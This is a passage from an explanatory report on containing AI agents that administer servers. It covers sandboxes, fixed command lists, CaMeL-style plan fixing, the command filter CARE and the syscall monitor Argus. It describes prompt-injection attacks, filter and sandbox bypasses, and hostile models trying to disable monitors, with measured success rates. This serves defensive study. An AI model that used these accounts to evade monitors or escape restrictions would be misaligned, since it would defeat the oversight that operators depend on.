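The simplest limit is a separate account for the agent. If that account can read the web server's logs and write only to the build cache, the kernel blocks everything else, including a deletion that the model, a reviewer and an administrator have all approved. When the agent runs under the key holder's account, it has the same permissions as the key holder.

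Logins for outside services need more care, because an agent that can read a password can also leak it. Strands Agents' *Strands Shell Security Model* describes a restricted shell for agents that keeps such secrets out of the model's reach. The shell adds the secret to a web request as the request leaves, only for approved addresses, and doesn't add it again if the website redirects the request. A hostile model couldn't take the secret and use it after the session ends, but it could still misuse the service during the session, so the login should permit as little as possible.

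Network restrictions can stop an agent from sending files to an unknown address or fetching an attacker's program. They don't stop it from deleting files, and an attacker can still exploit approved channels. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a system that allows email, where a planted instruction can still make the agent send out sensitive data in a plausible message. Approving a large code-hosting site creates the same weakness, since the attacker can open an account there.

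How much a sandbox protects depends on its settings. Strands Shell starts with no files, network access or secrets, and the developer adds what the agent needs. The developer can give the agent a copy of a directory, so that the agent's edits never reach the originals, or direct access to the real files. Copying is the default in the configuration file, but direct access is the default when a developer sets up the shell from Python or Node.js code.

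Strands Agents calls the product "a mediation layer, not a hardened sandbox". It runs inside the developer's program, so it doesn't protect against an attacker who exploits a flaw in that program. The documentation recommends adding a container or a small virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) for hostile code.

Stronger boundaries can fail too. In July 2026, Pillar Security disclosed ways to get past the security boundaries of four popular coding tools, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*. Dinaburg (2026), in *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, warns that a virtual machine alone may not contain a sufficiently advanced agent.

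W therefore depends on both the sandbox and how good the hostile model is at finding flaws, so an estimate based on last year's models may be too low.

### Operations from a fixed list

Allowing fewer actions leaves fewer places for flaws. *Agent Restricted Shell (rshell)* documents a tool from the monitoring company Datadog that lets an AI system inspect a customer's server. The tool accepts much of the usual shell syntax but never starts a real shell. Datadog rewrote each command and left out the dangerous options. For example, the file search can't delete the files it finds, and the process list never includes arguments or environment variables, which can contain passwords.

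The tool can't write to files, run the server's own programs or send data over the network, and it can read files only in approved directories. Datadog controls which commands are available and can switch one off immediately if it finds a flaw. Customers can further restrict both the commands and the directories.

In the disk-space example, a model with these operations could measure every directory, search the logs, and find deleted files that still take up space because a program has them open. It couldn't free any space, so the key holder would have to delete the files herself, which gives her a chance to remember the auditors.

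The same limits apply when the request comes from a developer's command-line tool rather than an AI system. SSH has long offered a similar restriction through forced commands, an option described in OpenBSD's manual that ties a key to one command. The forced program can also check what the user asked for and choose from a list of permitted commands. Gitolite, which hosts software projects, works this way, so many people can access the projects over SSH without any of them getting a shell.

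If a backup key has a forced command, someone who steals it can run the backup and little else. The administrator should also switch off SSH's forwarding features for that key, or the thief may be able to use the server to reach other machines.

A fixed operation restricts the model less when it accepts a wider range of inputs. For example, an operation that deletes any directory the model names would allow most of the damage that a shell allows.

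### Settling the plan before reading

A fixed list limits which operations exist, but an attacker may still get the model to use them in the wrong order or for the wrong purpose. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, fixes the steps of a task before the agent reads anything a stranger could have written. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works:

1. A planning model reads the user's request, but no untrusted content, and writes a short program for the whole task.
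2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the task needs something from untrusted text, a second model with no tools reads the text and returns a value. The planning model never sees it.
4. The interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, written policies check these labels and allow or refuse the call.

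In one of their examples, the program reads the messages in a chat channel, has the second model find Bob's email address, and sends him the time of a meeting. A planted message can't add a step that deletes files, because the program is already written. A parameterised query protects a database in much the same way. The message can still make the second model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, which step 5 is meant to catch.

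CaMeL does well on the hostile-model test when the second model is the hostile one, because that model can do nothing worse than return wrong values. If the planning model is hostile or misreads the request, the program is wrong from the start and the written policies are the only remaining safeguard.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClawGuard*, call CaMeL incompatible with open-ended agents that choose each step after seeing the result of the last. An administrator diagnosing a fault works in the same way.

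One response is to plan for every likely outcome in advance. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applied this to agents that operate a graphical interface. The plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four in the text-based test that CaMeL's developers used. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance that leading models achieved without the restriction.

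An attacker could still mislead such an agent about what was on the screen and make it follow the wrong branch of its plan. Suppose the plan for the example server includes "if the update caused the failures, reinstall the old version". A false log entry can then trigger that step without containing any instruction.

ClawGuard, a system by Zhao and colleagues, fixes less in advance. It derives rules about commands, files and websites from the user's request before the agent opens anything, and the user confirms them. Ordinary software then checks every tool call against the rules and asks the user about unclear cases. In three tests with malicious add-ons or tool descriptions, the average share of attacks that failed rose from 57–76% to 87–94%. Asking the user brings back some of the problems of permission prompts.

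*AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lets the main agent choose its steps as it goes but keeps outside text away from it. Separate worker agents read that text and return only values in a set format. Attacks succeeded 0.78% of the time in one test and 4.25% in another. The agent also completed slightly more harmless tasks than an undefended agent (64.36% compared with 63.54%), perhaps because its context contained less irrelevant text.

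Fixing the plan early also lets software check all of it before anything runs. Nikolaou and colleagues' system, CaMeLoT, converts the plan into a finite set of states and searches every path through them for rule violations. One of their rules requires approval from the incident team before the agent cuts a machine off from the network. A rule for the example server could require a backup before any deletion. If the search finds a violation, the planning model gets the offending path and tries to repair the plan. CaMeLoT doesn't work out how many times a loop will run, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

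These guarantees can fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, connected three agents that each used CaMeL. The first two correctly treated a planted instruction as untrusted data. But one then included it in a request to the third, which trusted the whole request and sent private data to the attacker.

The repair sends instructions and data between agents separately. In a larger test, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with the repair. The drop from 0.2% to 0.0% matters despite its size because an attacker who finds one text that works can use it again.

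A shell makes all of these designs harder to apply. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) argues that neither CaMeL nor FIDES, a similar system, gives a sound guarantee for agents that write and run arbitrary code. A shell also takes a whole command as text, so it can interpret an untrusted value that the plan puts into a command as part of the instruction, as can happen with a badly quoted file name. CaMeL therefore protects a server better when its tools are fixed operations than when they include a shell.

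### Filtering the text of a command

Many administrators will want an agent with a real shell anyway. CARE, from July 2026, checks each command just before it runs. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, designed it so that ordinary software decides most cases:

1. **Normalising.** CARE rewrites the command in a standard form, undoing unusual quoting and simple disguises without running anything.
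2. **Structure.** It splits the command into its parts and scores suspicious features, such as commands nested inside others.
3. **Meaning.** It puts the main program in a risk class, from read-only to destructive, and raises the score for dangerous options.
4. **Paths.** It works out which files the command would touch. Reading a system file scores low, while changing one or opening a file of secrets scores high.
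5. **Known patterns.** It compares the command with 139 rules, most of them based on public catalogues of attack techniques.
6. **Decision.** It combines the four scores, each between 0 and 1. Commands below 0.15 run, and commands at 0.35 or above don't.
7. **Uncertain cases.** For a score in between, CARE blocks the command if one kind of evidence is strong enough. Otherwise a language model decides, and blocks when unsure.

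The combined score is

0.3 × meaning + 0.3 × paths + 0.3 × patterns + 0.1 × structure

No single score can contribute more than 0.30, so blocking a command at step 6 takes at least two kinds of evidence. In one of the paper's examples, a command scored 0.60 for meaning and zero for everything else. The total was 0.18, so the command went to the language model, which blocked it.

Liu and colleagues tested CARE on 220 dangerous and 329 harmless commands. It caught 75.91% of the dangerous commands and blocked three (0.91%) of the harmless ones. Its F1 score, which combines the share of dangerous commands caught with the share of blocks that were correct, was 85.64%. A check took 2.32 milliseconds on average, far less than a review in aegish, mainly because only 23 of the 549 commands went to the language model.

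The researchers then had a model write 600 commands for harmful goals and ran them in isolated containers.

| Protection | Attack commands that ran successfully |
|---|---|
| None | 74.83% |
| CARE | 52.50% |
| CARE without the language model | 37.33% |

The language model made the result worse by releasing 91 commands that would have done harm. In the first test, it had released only three harmless ones. The same model had written the attack commands, which the researchers think may explain why it released so many. Without the model, CARE still let through half of the attacks that would have worked.

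CARE also judges each command separately, so it can miss harm spread over several steps. In terms of the hostile-model test, it mostly lowers p. A hostile model can keep looking for a form of the command that passes, and any command that passes runs with all the account's permissions.

Adversa AI surveyed 11 popular open-source agents and found that attackers could bypass the command filters of 10, according to SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026). Any filter in front of a separate shell has to predict how that shell will interpret the text. Datadog's tool avoids this problem because the same program checks and runs each command.

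### Checking system calls against the task

Argus, which Kashyap and colleagues published in November 2026, avoids the problem by checking what a command does instead of what it looks like. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature for running small, verified programs inside the kernel, to follow the agent and every process it starts.

Argus uses the user's own words to list the files and websites the task involves. Text that the agent reads later can't add to that list. Argus holds four kinds of action until they are authorised: sending data over the network, changing files outside the working directory, deleting files that existed before the session, and sending signals to unrelated processes, for instance to stop them.

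Argus first uses ordinary software to check whether the user's request or the administrator's settings cover an action. If they don't, a separate language model decides and must be at least 70% confident to approve it. Argus also tracks secrets. Once a process has read a password file, it can send data only to destinations named in the user's request, unless the language model approves another destination.

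When Argus rejects an action, it stops the process responsible and lets the agent try another way. After ten rejections, it ends the session.

The researchers tested Argus with real shell commands in 126 attack scenarios and counted an attack as successful if it worked in any of five runs. A false alarm is an alert during a task with no attack.

| Model | Attacks succeeded without Argus | With Argus | False alarms |
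|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 38.9% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 27.9% |

Completion of the user's tasks fell by only 0.7 percentage points on average. Some attacks tried to shut Argus down, and none succeeded.

GPT-5.1 followed nearly every planted instruction, so its results approximate a test of a hostile model. Attacks still succeeded in 49 of the 126 scenarios. In 14 of those, the malicious instruction was part of the user's own request, which Argus trusts. Many of the others looked like ordinary work, such as reading a file or visiting a web page.

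A vague request weakens the protection further. "Free up disk space on the server" names no files, so the language model would have to decide whether to allow each deletion of an old log. Argus would then be another model reviewer, though a hostile agent would find it hard to bypass.

With GPT-5.1, CaMeL stopped 54.8% of the attacks and completed 77.0% of tasks, while Argus stopped 61.1% and completed 98.2%. Argus's developers also wrote the benchmark, so another team might get different results. CaMeL's result is low for a system that fixes its plan in advance, perhaps because these agents acted through a shell.

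### Whether the restriction does all the work

One could conclude that the restriction, rather than the model, protects the server. The worst that Datadog's read-only operations can do is nearly the same whether a model or a person chooses them. A company could give its staff the operations directly, without a model.

This is right about the worst case but overlooks how often attacks succeed. In the Argus tests, 8.1% of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 without any outside limit, compared with 38.9% against GPT-5.1 with one. A model that resists attacks does protect the server, although nobody can guarantee that it will resist the next one.

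A model can make a narrow interface usable for people who would otherwise need a full shell. With a web page of buttons, users can only look up what its designer thought of. If a support worker wants to know how often one customer's orders failed each hour last week, a model can combine Datadog's search and counting commands to find out. Without the model, a worker who doesn't know those commands might have to ask someone who does, or the company might give somebody on the support team a shell.

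The table uses the example server's illustrative figures to show how much this matters for one support worker who only needs to look things up. It assumes that a thief or a hostile model could cause a harm of at most 10 with read-only operations. It leaves out bad advice from the model, as well as flaws in the server's software and supply chain, which are the same in each case.

| Path (illustrative figures) | Full shell | Read-only operations | Read-only operations through a model |
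|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen or guessed credential | 2% × 100 = 2.0 | 2% × 10 = 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Worker tricked into running a command | 1% × 100 = 1.0 | 1% × 10 = 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Worker's own mistake | 20% × 20 = 4.0 | none | none |
| Planted text | none | none | 1% × 10 = 0.10 |
| Model supplier, harness or plugins | none | none | 0.2% × 10 = 0.02 |
| Total | 7.0 | 0.30 | 0.42 |

The restriction lowers the risk by 6.7, and the model raises it by 0.12. If every worker could use the operations without the model's help, adding the model would slightly increase the risk. But if a share s of the workers would get a full shell without the model, the average risk without it would be 0.30 + 6.7s, and the model would lower that average whenever s is above 0.12 / 6.7, or about 2%.

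There is some evidence that models can work within tight limits. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that their restrictions reduced the strongest models' performance only modestly, and that the reduction tended to shrink as models improved. The agents in the Argus tests usually found another way to finish a task after being blocked. But none of these studies examined whether an organisation then removed anyone's shell access. If an organisation adds the model and its support staff keep their shells, it takes on the model's risks without reducing the risks of staff access.
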